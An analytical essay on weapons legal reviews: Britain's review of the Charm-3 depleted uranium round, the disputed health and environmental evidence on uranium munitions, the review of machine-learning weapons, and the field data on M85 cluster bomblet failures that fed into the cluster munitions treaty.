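Britain reviewed one controversial weapon, the Charm-3 anti-tank round, years after introducing it. The round is made with depleted uranium, a very dense metal that is chemically toxic and slightly radioactive. According to the UK government's *Depleted Uranium*, British forces fired less than 2.9 tonnes of it in the wars of 1991 and 2003, in tank rounds and a naval gun. The navy stopped using it in 2005, which left the tank round as Britain's only uranium munition.

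In 2011 the armed forces minister, Nick Harvey, had to apologise to Parliament for telling MPs that a ministry review had found uranium weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, when no such review had taken place. Officials had not broken the law, because the duty to review weapons came from Additional Protocol I, which Britain ratified in January 1998, after the uranium round Charm-3 had entered service. In December 2011 Harvey told Parliament that more than 1,800 British weapons and systems predated the duty, which was not retrospective. The episode led the campaign group Article 36 to ask how rigorous British reviews were in general.

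Harvey (2012) explained that he ordered a review anyway, "as a special case", because of concerns in Parliament and among campaigners. Years earlier, McClelland had accepted that weapons already in service at ratification needed no review, but suggested that it might be prudent to review those under international scrutiny so that the government could defend them better.

Britain also had a practical reason to settle the matter. *UK to review DU munitions*, a report by Iran's state news agency, IRNA, noted that the round was out of production and that its propellant charges would expire in 2013, so Britain would soon have to relicense, replace or scrap it. For the reason Harvey gave, the report was wrong to describe the review as a requirement of the Geneva Conventions.

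Although this was Charm-3's first review, the lawyers faced the same task as in a reopened one, because scientists had been studying the effects of uranium munitions since the 1991 Gulf War. In July 2012 Harvey announced that British forces could lawfully use the round in an international armed conflict. The lawyers had applied five tests, which closely match the ones McClelland described in 2003.

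| Test | Harvey's reason for concluding that Charm-3 passed |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty specifically prohibit it? | No treaty bans depleted uranium in weapons |
| Is it of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering? | Studies by the World Health Organization were reassuring, and the army still needed the round |
| Can soldiers use it discriminately? | Crew training, the weapon's design and automated targeting make this possible |
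| Will it cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage? | Radiation doses from residue are well below natural levels, and science has shown no proven link to a significant risk |
| Where is the law heading? | States still choose uranium for anti-tank rounds and have not agreed to ban it |

Harvey added that no tank round made of another material had been shown to have a comparable effect on its target. This is relevant to the suffering test, but his reasons were incomplete. For an anti-tank round, that test is mostly about the crew of the enemy tank. He cited studies of long-term environmental and health effects but did not compare the wounds from uranium rounds with those from other rounds.

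Harvey's answer on discrimination was also incomplete. Training and targeting systems help a crew hit an enemy tank, but they do not affect where the dust goes afterwards. The spread of the dust matters under Article 51 too, but Harvey discussed the residue only under the environmental test, which has a very high threshold. If the studies he relied on were right, Charm-3 would have passed even if he had considered the dust under Article 51. But a weapon with more dangerous residue could pass the same five tests if reviewers equated discrimination with accuracy.

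The phrase "no proven link" shows that the burden of proof was on the government's critics, who had to show that uranium dust was harmful. Harvey also cited the measured radiation doses, which were positive evidence of low risk. Scientists still dispute parts of the health evidence, but a government that requires proof of harm before it gives up a weapon can keep it for a long time while such disputes continue.

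Harvey expected the army to use Charm-3 only in tank battles, and therefore rarely, but he did not say that the lawyers had made this a condition of approval. In February 2012 campaigners and parliamentarians had written to him asking for transparency. In *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews*, Moyes (2012) argued that society should have some oversight of how the state decides it is acceptable to kill and injure people in its name. Harvey published his reasons but kept the review itself confidential as legal advice, so the public could not check whether the lawyers had set such a condition or how they had treated studies with contrary findings.

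McClelland doubts that partial publication would help. A review contains details of what a weapon can and cannot do, and he thinks a version without them would be worthless for judging how rigorous the lawyers had been. His argument is persuasive for data on armour penetration, but much less so for the scientific evidence on uranium, most of which was already public. Other countries are more open. Parks told an expert meeting in 2001 that most American review reports were unclassified and that the public could request them under freedom of information law.

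### Reviews that restart automatically

Charm-3 was reviewed because a minister had made a mistake in front of Parliament. The campaign group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic looked for a more dependable trigger for reviews. They compared weapons reviews with British and European rules on medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and the less-lethal weapons police use. Regulators in these fields also have to make workable decisions about risks they only partly understand.

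Their initial findings suggested that states could divide a review into phases, repeat it automatically during the weapon's life, and start a further review whenever new evidence of harm appears. Independent bodies could also enforce compliance, and somebody in government could be politically accountable for the outcome. The army might then have to review its shell every five years even if nobody complained, and it would have to review the shell again as soon as the study of the dust appeared.

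The group accepted that not every part of these regimes would carry over. Doctors can report a drug's side effects to a regulator, but villagers on a former battlefield usually have no way to report an illness to the army that shelled them. An automatic review of an old weapon is only as reliable as its data, so somebody would have to collect data from places the army may have left years ago.

Independent oversight would also meet resistance. McClelland rejects an international reviewing agency because states would never disclose the performance of their weapons to it. A national body whose staff had security clearance would largely avoid this objection. Automatic reviews alone would not change the burden of proof. Britain could have reviewed Charm-3 every five years and concluded each time that nobody had proved a link to harm.

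### Weapons that learn or receive updates

Unlike the shell, which had not changed between the army's purchase and the study, a weapon that uses machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, can change after approval. Engineers may retrain it, or it may keep learning in service.

Buchan describes several difficulties for reviewers. Developers often can't explain why such a system behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly due to luck. Its training data may be biased or incomplete, and it may then act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. If it continues to learn, it may develop behaviour that no tester saw. An enemy can also interfere with it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

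Even so, Buchan does not think the law requires continuous review. He applies the same test as for other weapons, which is whether there has been a material change. A state has to carry out a new review if it modifies software that defends its own networks so that the software can pursue attackers into theirs, but not if it makes an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel. Australia takes a broader view in its official guide of April 2024, which Buchan cites. It plans to extend the review of autonomous weapons from the first idea through to use in service.

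Retraining is the hardest case for Buchan's test. Teaching a system to recognise a new class of target plainly changes what it can do. A routine security patch probably changes nothing that matters legally. But engineers may also retrain a system on newer images to make it better at its existing job. Its purpose is the same, yet it may mistake civilians for soldiers more often in some conditions. Nobody can tell whether that change is material without testing the system again.

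Buchan's rule therefore works only if armies monitor these weapons closely. Armies already check how effective their equipment is in service. For a weapon that learns, engineers would also need to test each new version, compare the results with those the lawyers relied on, and record when the weapon misidentifies people or objects. The lawyers could then step in when errors exceeded an agreed limit, without repeating the whole review after every update. This would be less demanding than continuous legal review and would give Australia's approach much of its practical benefit.

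A new setting can matter as much as new software. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it is reliable. If the army then sends it to a mountain war in winter, the test results no longer apply, even though the vehicle is unchanged. Experts at a 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons wanted commanders and their legal advisers to know which conditions a review covered, so that they could tell when they needed a new review and when ordinary legal advice would be enough.

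Some software may go unreviewed because it isn't part of a weapon. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it reviews a program that recommends targets to human analysts only if the program is an integral part of a weapon system. Britain reviews software that processes target data. Buchan would also require a review of Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, because it directly affects an army's ability to attack even though people make the final decision. On this view, a material change to such a program would require a new review even if the bombs and aircraft stayed the same.

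Buchan would also require technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the system to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may conclude that the army cannot deploy it. A system with unexplained behaviour would face restrictions before it had hurt anyone, whereas Charm-3 stayed in service because nobody had proved that it did significant harm.

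## Depleted uranium: a legal judgement that rests on disputed evidence

When Nick Harvey announced in 2012 that Charm-3 was lawful, he relied on reassuring studies by international bodies. Most people who give an opinion on uranium munitions rely on the same few studies. Some lawyers conclude from them that the munitions are lawful, while campaigners argue that any use is already illegal. Much of this disagreement is about what the studies could detect, particularly in civilians.

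### Why armies fire uranium, and how it reaches people

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ in mass and radioactivity. Most nuclear reactors, and all uranium bombs, need a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, so enrichment plants concentrate it. Depleted uranium is the material left over from this process, and it is considerably less radioactive than natural uranium but has the same chemical toxicity.

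Armies want depleted uranium because it is dense, cheap and good at piercing armour. The Lieber Institute's *United States Transfers Depleted Uranium Rounds to Ukraine* (2023), an article by the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Kevin Coble, quotes the US Department of Defense's explanation that a rod of another metal tends to flatten like a mushroom as it enters armour, while a uranium rod sheds material from its sides and stays sharp. Uranium therefore goes deeper than tungsten at the same range. American forces have used it in ammunition for tanks, aircraft cannon and naval guns, and in the armour of Abrams tanks.

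Schmitt and Coble report that American forces in the 1991 Gulf War fired close to 10,000 uranium rounds from tanks, more than 67,000 from Harrier jets and more than 780,000 from A-10 attack aircraft. The total came to about 340 tons. Aircraft fired about 99% of the rounds, although each tank round is much heavier. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, A-10s may have fired as many as 181,000 more.

How people are exposed to depleted uranium depends partly on what the round hits. If it hits armour, part of the metal burns and forms a fine dust, which people in or near the vehicle can inhale. A round that misses may bury itself in the ground, where it corrodes over many years and can release uranium into groundwater. Children may swallow contaminated soil, and scrap dealers may be exposed when they cut up wrecked tanks. Soldiers who survive a hit may carry fragments in their bodies for life.

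Depleted uranium mostly gives off alpha particles, which cannot get through the skin, so it does most of its harm inside the body. Inhaled uranium particles irradiate the lungs, and dissolved uranium can damage the kidneys. A good health study therefore needs data on how much uranium each person took in, but hardly anyone measured this on the battlefields of 1991.

### Evidence from soldiers

Soldiers in a vehicle struck by a uranium round inhale more dust than anyone else. In 2001 a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, estimated how much they would take in and applied standard models of radiation risk. It concluded that even under the most unfavourable conditions, their lifetime risk of dying of lung cancer was unlikely to be more than double the general population's. It expected the extra cancer risk for most other soldiers to be too small to detect. In its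 second report, in 2002, the group added that the most heavily exposed soldiers might suffer kidney damage.

These results are calculated from assumed doses, so their accuracy depends on the assumptions. They are reassuring for most people, but a doubled risk of lung cancer would be a serious harm to the few soldiers concerned.

American doctors have followed some of those soldiers. Uranium rounds from their own side hit several American crews in 1991, and a veterans' hospital programme in Baltimore has examined about 80 of the survivors, usually every two years. Men with fragments in their bodies still excrete raised levels of uranium decades later, which confirms their exposure. The United Nations committee on the effects of atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, reviewed the research in 2016. Schmitt and Coble report that it found no clinically significant disease in exposed veterans compared with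 their peers, and no clinically meaningful harm from embedded fragments.

This is strong evidence that heavy exposure does not commonly cause kidney failure or other obvious illness in adult men, but much weaker evidence about rare diseases. If none of 80 men developed a particular cancer, we could say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3.7%. An extra risk of one in a hundred would matter a great deal to public health, yet it would produce, on average, less than one additional case in a group of this size. The men also provide little evidence about effects on children or pregnancy.

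Animal experiments give some reason for caution about fragments. In 2002 American researchers reported that rats with pieces of depleted uranium in their muscles developed tumours around the larger pieces more often than rats with similar pieces of tantalum, another heavy metal. Rats form tumours around foreign objects more readily than people do, so the result does not predict cancer in veterans with fragments, but it is why doctors continue to monitor them.

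A separate dispute concerns Gulf War illness, the chronic fatigue, pain and memory problems that many veterans of the 1991 war report. In 2021 Randall Parrish and Robert Haley published measurements of uranium isotopes in the urine of about 150 veterans, some ill and some healthy. They found no sign that the ill veterans had inhaled depleted uranium, and concluded that dust from the munitions had not caused the illness. The International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW) criticised the article, which it described as "denying" the link.

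Parrish and Haley's result matters because their method can detect exposure from long ago. A factory at Colonie, in New York State, released uranium dust until the early 1980s. More than twenty years later, in an earlier study, a team that included Parrish found depleted uranium in the urine of former workers and some residents. But the veterans' study tested only whether depleted uranium explained one illness, and it was far too small to show whether uranium causes rare cancers.

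### Evidence from battlefields and civilians

Researchers studying civilians' exposure have mostly tested the environment rather than people. In November 2000 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) sent a team to 11 of the 112 sites in Kosovo that NATO had listed as targets of uranium rounds. The team took 355 samples, mainly of soil, water and plants. It found spent rounds and contamination close to where they had struck, but no widespread ground contamination. In Bosnia in 2002, more than seven years after the attacks there, another UNEP team found traces of depleted uranium in drinking water and air, at levels too low to raise health concerns.

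The surveys are good evidence that contamination was local and radiation doses low at the sites the teams visited. But the Kosovo team arrived well over a year after the bombing. By then wind and rain had dispersed much of the fine dust, so the team could not find out what nearby villagers had inhaled in the first days. It also could not rule out later contamination of wells, because buried rounds corrode slowly, so UNEP recommended continued monitoring of water.

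The most detailed surveys also took place where armies had used relatively little uranium. NATO fired about 10 tons in Kosovo, roughly a thirtieth of what American forces fired in the Gulf in 1991. An international assessment of southern Iraq came much later. In 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on samples from four areas there and found no radiological hazard to the population from the residues. The agency did not examine the health of the people living in those areas.

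Reports from Iraqi doctors are more alarming but difficult to interpret. In 2012 Muhsin Al-Sabbak and colleagues reported that the rate of birth defects at a maternity hospital in Basra had risen 17-fold, from 1.37 per 1,000 births in 1994–95 to 23 in 2003. However, countries with good medical records usually find major defects in about 20 to 30 of every 1,000 births, so the later figure is close to normal, and the earlier one is so low that the hospital had probably missed most cases. The comparison also starts three years after the 1991 war, so it cannot show whether that war changed the rate. When the researchers tested for metals, they drew attention mainly to lead and mercury.

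In Fallujah, Chris Busby and colleagues surveyed 711 households in 2010 and reported rates of cancer and infant death far above those in neighbouring countries. Residents described their families' illnesses, often without medical records, and people who have suffered in a war may be more willing to take part. The researchers did not know what each person had been exposed to. It is also uncertain whether American forces fired uranium munitions in the battles for Fallujah in 2004.

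By contrast, a survey of 10,800 households by Iraq's health ministry and the World Health Organization (WHO) found no clear evidence in 2013 of an unusually high rate of birth defects. Critics objected that interviewers had relied on mothers' memories instead of hospital records. The survey also did not measure uranium, so it could have missed an increase confined to families living beside contaminated wrecks.

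Even a well-run study can miss a real effect when a disease is rare. Roughly five in every 100,000 children develop leukaemia each year, so among 10,000 children living near old battlefields, researchers would expect about five cases in a decade. If uranium doubled the risk, they would expect ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more cases about 3% of the time, so ten would be a reasonable threshold for warning of a raised risk. But that threshold would miss a true doubling about 46% of the time. Researchers in Basra would also have had to trace families displaced by war and reconstruct records from years of sanctions.

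People near a battlefield may also take in several poisons at once. A 2025 report by a United Nations expert lists lead, copper and depleted uranium among the metals that military activity leaves in soil and water. It links these metals to neurological, cardiovascular and reproductive risks for civilians and service members. The report identifies a hazard, but it doesn't separate the effects of uranium from those of lead, for which the evidence is much stronger.

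Courts have sometimes compensated people who blame uranium for their illness. ICBUW welcomed a January 2026 judgment by a court in Vršac, Serbia, in a case that Dragan Antić had brought against the Serbian state. He alleged failures by Serbian authorities, so the court was not deciding whether NATO's ammunition was lawful. A court can also accept a link between uranium and one person's illness on evidence that would not persuade an epidemiologist that the link holds in general.

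### How lawyers reach opposite conclusions

In 2000, the ICTY committee's report on NATO's bombing devoted one paragraph to depleted uranium rounds. The committee found no treaty banning them and no agreement among lawyers that using them violated the general principles of weapons law, though it acknowledged a developing scientific debate and thought such agreement might emerge. It also noted that the prosecutor had not charged anyone from any side in the Yugoslav wars with using depleted uranium or another potentially hazardous substance. The committee applied the same reasoning as for other environmental damage and recommended no investigation.

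The committee worked entirely from documents and finished before UNEP took its first uranium samples in Kosovo. Its conclusion was therefore mainly about the state of legal opinion. A scientific discovery might lead to the consensus it described, but would not automatically create one, because lawyers would still have to agree.

Schmitt and Coble had far more science to draw on when they wrote in 2023, after the United States announced that it would send uranium tank rounds to Ukraine. They concluded that the rounds are not unlawful as such. Part of their argument hardly depends on health evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers munitions designed to harm people through toxic chemicals, whereas uranium rounds are designed to pierce armour. Some critics also cite the preamble of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which expresses a wish to end radioactive contamination. Schmitt and Coble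 reply that the treaty deals with nuclear weapons.

Their environmental argument depends more on measurements. They say that contamination is local and fades into the natural background over days and years, and that radiation stays within accepted limits. They therefore doubt that even extensive use would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage. They take "long-term" to mean decades, as the drafters of Additional Protocol I did, while the ICTY committee spoke only of years. Slow contamination of groundwater could count as long-term under the committee's reading but not under theirs.

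Schmitt and Coble argue that depleted uranium rounds do not cause unnecessary suffering. They say the studies of veterans show no meaningful additional harm, and that any such harm would be necessary because the rounds are more powerful against tanks. The second reason relies heavily on the military advantage. Under the balance Greenwood described, a small gain in penetration might justify a slight health risk to enemy crews but not a grave one.

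They also consider the rounds discriminate, because gunners can aim them accurately and the wind that spreads the dust also dilutes it. This goes further than Harvey's answer on Charm-3, which dealt only with aiming. But dilution reduces each person's dose while exposing more people. Dilution makes the dust harmless only if small doses are harmless, or nearly so, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

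Campaigners start from the possibility of harm. In *Again great majority of UN Member States (152/4/30) in favor* (2025), ICBUW argues that using uranium weapons is already illegal and calls for a treaty banning them completely. The coalition criticises Ukraine for describing Russia's warnings about uranium as misinformation, and says that both the aggressor and the defender must refrain from using uranium weapons. It is right that a state acting in self-defence must follow the same weapons law as its attacker. It is harder to show that the existing rules prohibit uranium weapons, because a possibility of harm isn't enough for a weapon to be illegal under them.

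Both sides cite the WHO. In 2023 a White House spokesman said it had found no increase in cancer after exposure to uranium. According to ICBUW, Guatemala told the United Nations in 2024 that the WHO had confirmed uranium's dangers. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Guatemala was describing the hazard and the White House was describing the risk. Scientists agree that uranium is toxic in sufficient quantity, which makes it a hazard, but the WHO has found little sign that the doses people received made them ill.

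A third position is that the uncertainty is itself the legal problem. To decide whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or has indiscriminate effects, a reviewer must know what it does. If the long-term effects of uranium are unknown, nobody can reliably say whether the rounds pass these tests. Lawyers who take this view would use the precautionary principle to restrict the rounds in the meantime. But reviewers never have complete knowledge of any weapon, and if they needed it, they could not approve a new rifle. The argument therefore requires some standard for how much evidence is enough.

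### Whether missing evidence is being read as evidence of safety

Schmitt and Coble rely on UNEP's findings and "the lack of countervailing evidence". They note that by December 2022 governments had sent the United Nations nothing to contradict the findings of a 2010 report. They also cite the General Assembly's repeated statement that research has not given a detailed enough account of uranium's potential long-term effects. From this they conclude that serious harm to a population's health is improbable. But the Assembly's statement supports the conclusion that the long-term effects are uncertain, not that harm is unlikely.

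The silence of most governments is not very informative either. The United Nations report *Effects of the use of armaments and ammunitions containing depleted uranium* (2018) contains replies from ten governments and the IAEA. The UN has 193 member states, but its 2024 report of the same title contains only six replies. Most governments have no contaminated land to study, and those that fired depleted uranium rounds have little reason to look for harm.

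A study that finds no harm is informative only to the extent that it would probably have detected harm if there were any. In the leukaemia example, researchers would get a reassuring result 97% of the time if uranium had no effect, and 46% of the time if it doubled the risk. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50% chance should lower the probability of a doubling to about 32% after a reassuring result, but keep it at 50% if nobody had done the study.

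This does not make Schmitt and Coble's conclusion unreasonable, because they have positive evidence of safety as well as a lack of reported harm. The Baltimore veterans took in far more uranium than most civilians would, and decades of examinations have found no pattern of serious disease. Field teams have measured low radiation doses. These findings make it unlikely that the rounds commonly cause severe illness in adults. The evidence is thinner for children, pregnant women, and people who may drink from contaminated wells in thirty years' time.

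Schmitt and Coble also recommend cleaning up areas where armies have used the rounds extensively and monitoring the people and environment there. Their article therefore allows for new findings, but a state that declines to monitor can keep truthfully reporting that it knows of no harm.

### Votes at the United Nations and national bans

In 1996 and 1997 a United Nations human rights sub-commission listed uranium munitions among weapons that raised concern under the rule against unnecessary suffering. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2007, with 136 states in favour, five against and 36 abstaining. It adopted another in 2008 and one every two years from 2010 to 2024, ten in all. The resolutions ask governments for information and encourage research. They are not binding and do not declare the munitions illegal.

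The 2012 resolution added a reference to precaution, recalling in its preamble UNEP's view that major scientific uncertainties remained, especially about groundwater, and that a precautionary approach was needed. The wording was cautious, since the Assembly repeated a recommendation by one of its own agencies and did not order any state to stop firing the rounds. The resolution passed by 155 votes to four, with 27 abstentions.

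On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/49 by 152 votes to 4, with 30 abstentions. ICBUW reports that the text was identical to the 2022 version and that support had risen from 143 votes. The United States, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, and China did not take part. Russia and Ukraine both abstained, although Russia had publicly criticised uranium rounds in Ukraine.

Finland, Iceland, New Zealand and Sweden, which had voted in favour in 2022, also abstained. ICBUW suggests that recent membership of NATO, or the war in Ukraine, may explain the change. Recent NATO membership could explain it for Finland and Sweden, but not for Iceland, a founding member, or New Zealand, which is not a member. Belgium, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, all NATO members, still voted in favour.

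Support was therefore about the same as in 2012. These votes are hard to treat as the legal consensus that the ICTY committee thought might emerge, and they do not show that customary law bans the rounds. A government can support more research while believing that the rounds are lawful, and several states that use or possess them have consistently opposed even calls for more research.

Some governments want to go further. According to ICBUW's account of the 2024 replies, Mexico favoured legally binding standards, and Qatar proposed an intergovernmental group to examine how to control the munitions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) has reminded member states that the Assembly asked for an updated report at its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted in early November and the full Assembly a month later. On the same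 timetable, the next text would come to a vote in November and December 2026.

In 2007 Belgium became the first country to ban uranium weapons, with effect from 2009. Its law covers munitions and armour containing depleted uranium or other industrially produced uranium, so officials applying it need to know only what an object is made of. Costa Rica followed in 2011. These bans show that a legislature can act while scientists still disagree, but neither country gave up much, because Costa Rica has no army and Belgium's did not depend on uranium rounds.

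A national ban also has limited effects elsewhere, even within the European Union. According to ICBUW, the European Parliament approved new terms for sustainable investment in November 2025, replacing the category of "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons". The new category covers only anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. It excludes uranium munitions, although Belgium prohibits them.

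### Findings that would change the legal answer

Without a treaty banning them, uranium rounds could become unlawful in every use only if researchers found that they cause a kind of harm the general rules prohibit. More modest findings could still change where and how armies may fire them.

| Rule | Finding that would matter | Probable legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Surviving tank crews develop serious disease much more often than survivors of other anti-tank rounds, and another round works about as well | The round could become unlawful as such |
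| Indiscriminate effects | Dust or dissolved uranium seriously harms civilians wherever armies fire the rounds, and no limit on use prevents it | The round could become unlawful as such |
| Environmental damage | Severe contamination covers a large region and lasts for decades | States bound by the rule could not use the rounds on that scale |
| Proportionality and precautions in attack | People near strike sites have a measurable extra risk of disease | Commanders would have to count that risk and might have to avoid firing near homes and wells |

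The last finding is the most plausible, because the evidence so far suggests that any harm to civilians is concentrated around particular sites. Schmitt and Coble accept that proportionality depends on the target and the quantity fired, and they contrast a main battle tank with a truck, and one 30 mm round with 340 tons. If researchers showed even a modest risk to nearby families, it would become very hard to defend firing thousands of uranium rounds at trucks that ordinary ammunition could destroy.

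New evidence could also strengthen the case for keeping the rounds. Suppose researchers tested the urine of several thousand people in southern Iraq for depleted uranium, followed their health for years, and found no extra disease in those with the highest exposure. That would be much better evidence of safety than the absence of complaints to the United Nations. Finding depleted uranium in almost nobody's urine would also weaken the claim that dust from the munitions caused Basra's birth defects.

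Such a study needs money and access. According to ICBUW's summary, the 2024 replies to the United Nations included a proposal for a voluntary fund for independent research and clean-up, to which the states responsible for the contamination would contribute first. Such a fund would partly correct the present arrangement, in which the users of a weapon have the best records of where they fired it but the least interest in studying the result.

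Researchers may be able to start sampling sooner in current wars. In May 2026 Ukraine's security service reported finding depleted uranium in warhead fragments from a Russian R-60 missile after an attack in Chernihiv region, according to ICBUW. ICBUW's *Are U.S. warplanes firing depleted uranium at Iranian targets?* (2026) raises the same concern about American A-10s in the US war with Iran, though sending the aircraft does not prove that they fired uranium. If governments disclosed where they had used such rounds, researchers could sample air, water and urine within weeks, before the dust dispersed, which nobody did for the people of Basra in 1991.

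## How field data on cluster munitions led to a treaty

After Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, clearance teams in southern Lebanon could count the unexploded bomblets that cluster munitions had left behind. Unlike uranium dust, an unexploded bomblet usually stays where it lands, and a trained searcher can photograph it and often work out which shell it came from. Within two years, 107 states had adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions.

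### Cluster munitions and their duds

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters small bombs called submunitions or bomblets. According to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introduction to the treaty, armies have used these weapons in scores of conflicts since the Second World War, and they have certain military advantages over a single large bomb of similar destructive force. But they endanger civilians, because the bomblets strike everything across a wide area and some fail to explode and may kill whoever disturbs them later. The share that fails to explode is called the dud rate.

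The general rules don't mention dud rates, but duds in a village add to the civilian harm that a commander must estimate before an attack. When British forces fired M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74%. If the true rate was 10%, they left more than 13 times as many duds as they expected. Human Rights Watch thought the promised low rate had made them less careful.

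### The M85 on the test range and in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet because older American bomblets so often failed to explode. If the M85's impact fuze fails, a burning delay is supposed to detonate the bomblet a few seconds after it lands. By 2007 many experts regarded the M85 as the most reliable bomblet of its kind. Several governments wanted any new treaty to exempt bomblets with such a self-destruct mechanism, or those with a dud rate below 1%, and the M85 was their best example.

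In 2006, Norway tested its M85 bomblets by firing 192 shells onto a flat gravel range in the mountains. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, a rate of 1.11%. This exceeded the 1% limit the government had set two years earlier, so it extended its moratorium on the weapon. However, the trial was a poor test of the self-destruct mechanism, because nearly every impact fuze worked on the hard ground. The mechanism detonated only 26 bomblets, and without it the dud rate would have been 1.38%.

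*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) measured the failure rate in combat. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while the country was promoting a treaty, so the researchers had some stake in the result, although Norway also stood to lose a large stock of these shells.

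Israel had not disclosed how many M85 shells it fired or where, so the team worked out the number from debris. Each shell leaves an empty casing, a base and the metal plate that pushes out the bomblets, and the casing often makes a distinct crater. Every shell of the type found in Lebanon held 49 bomblets. The searchers cleared the surface, used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and continued for 50 metres beyond the last object they found. They plotted each dud and included those the army had already removed if they could establish where they had been. They divided the number of duds by the number of bomblets fired to get the failure rate.

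The researchers confirmed 19 sites where the M85 had landed and studied six in detail. Three had enough evidence for a firm estimate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytarun, first site | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Aytarun, second site | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

That is 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, whereas a 1% rate would have produced about four. The researchers also left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left another 43 duds, and counting them would have raised the rate for the whole site to 25%.

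The main weakness of the study is that clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it is too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and a survey of single shells that left at least one dud would find an average failure rate of about 2.6%. A shell with six or more duds, like the one at Bafliyah, would occur about once in 100,000 firings if bomblets failed independently.

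The study was strong evidence against the claim that the M85's failure rate reliably stayed below 1% in combat. The researchers did not present 10% as the average for all M85 bomblets in Lebanon. At another site, a clearance organisation had estimated only 1.5–3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more.

The reason the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon is less clear. The ground was mostly hard there too, and the Israeli gunners were not under fire. The propellant may be one cause, since a stronger charge makes the shell spin faster and can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway the dud rate rose from 0.92% with the weaker charge to 1.47% with the stronger one, and Israeli guns could use an even stronger charge. The self-destruct mechanism also shares a detonator with the impact fuze and works only if the bomblet has fully armed. About half the duds from normally opened shells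 in Lebanon had armed, so in those bomblets both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed. These factors do not fully explain the tenfold difference.

### The manufacturer's figure

In February 2007, before the study appeared, IMI had given a much lower figure in a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry. It put the M85's "hazardous dud rate" at 0.06% and compared this with rates of 20–40% that the United Nations had reported for American bomblets. The comparison was misleading because IMI counted only armed duds, while the UN figures covered all duds.

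A rate of 0.06% is plausible for a test range. Only nine of the 104 Norwegian duds had armed, which gives a rate of about 0.1% on IMI's measure. The rate in Lebanon was around 5% on the same measure.

IMI's measure also depends on unarmed duds being harmless. Norway's defence research institute expected to confirm this when it put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport, but 18 exploded. Only 2.4% of the bomblets exploded when dropped 12 metres onto a steel floor, so an unarmed dud may survive a hard knock, but it can't be considered safe.

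IMI and other Israeli sources did not respond when the researchers asked about a closely related bomblet. Switzerland claimed that technical changes made its M85s different from those used in Lebanon. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not prevent most of the failures they had found.

### What each rate leaves on the ground

A percentage is a poor guide to the danger in a village because armies fire so many bomblets.

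| Bomblets fired | Duds at 1% | Duds at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One M85 shell: 49 | About 0.5 | About 5 |
| Twelve rockets from an American MLRS launcher: 7,728 | 77 | 773 |
| British M85s in Iraq, 2003: 102,802 | 1,028 | 10,280 |
| All types in Lebanon, 2006: about 4 million | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| All types in the 1991 Gulf War: about 20 million | 200,000 | 2 million |

Most of the bomblets in Lebanon were older American types with no self-destruct mechanism. The clearance coordination centre there thought that 25% of all bomblets had probably failed, which would mean about a million duds. The survey could not settle how many duds would be acceptable. Supporters of a 1% limit could fairly say that 40,000 duds, the number at that rate, would have been a great improvement. Opponents could answer that 40,000 was still intolerable, and that an army that believes its weapon leaves few duds may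 fire more of it.

A 1% limit would also have been hard to enforce. King and colleagues calculate that a tester who fires 10,000 bomblets can find at most 83 duds and still claim, with 95% confidence, that the true dud rate is below 1%. Few states test on that scale, and those that do can choose the ground, the propellant and which results to average. In 2006, for example, the British defence ministry combined a result of 2.3% from a trial in Norway with 0.74% from acceptance tests, and reported 1.9%.

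### How the burden of proof changed

Governments had discussed cluster munitions for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. According to Disarmament Insight, a blog that followed the negotiations, the separate Oslo Process came about because the CCW failed to act. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that 46 countries at a conference in Oslo in February 2007 pledged to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" by the end of 2008. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008.

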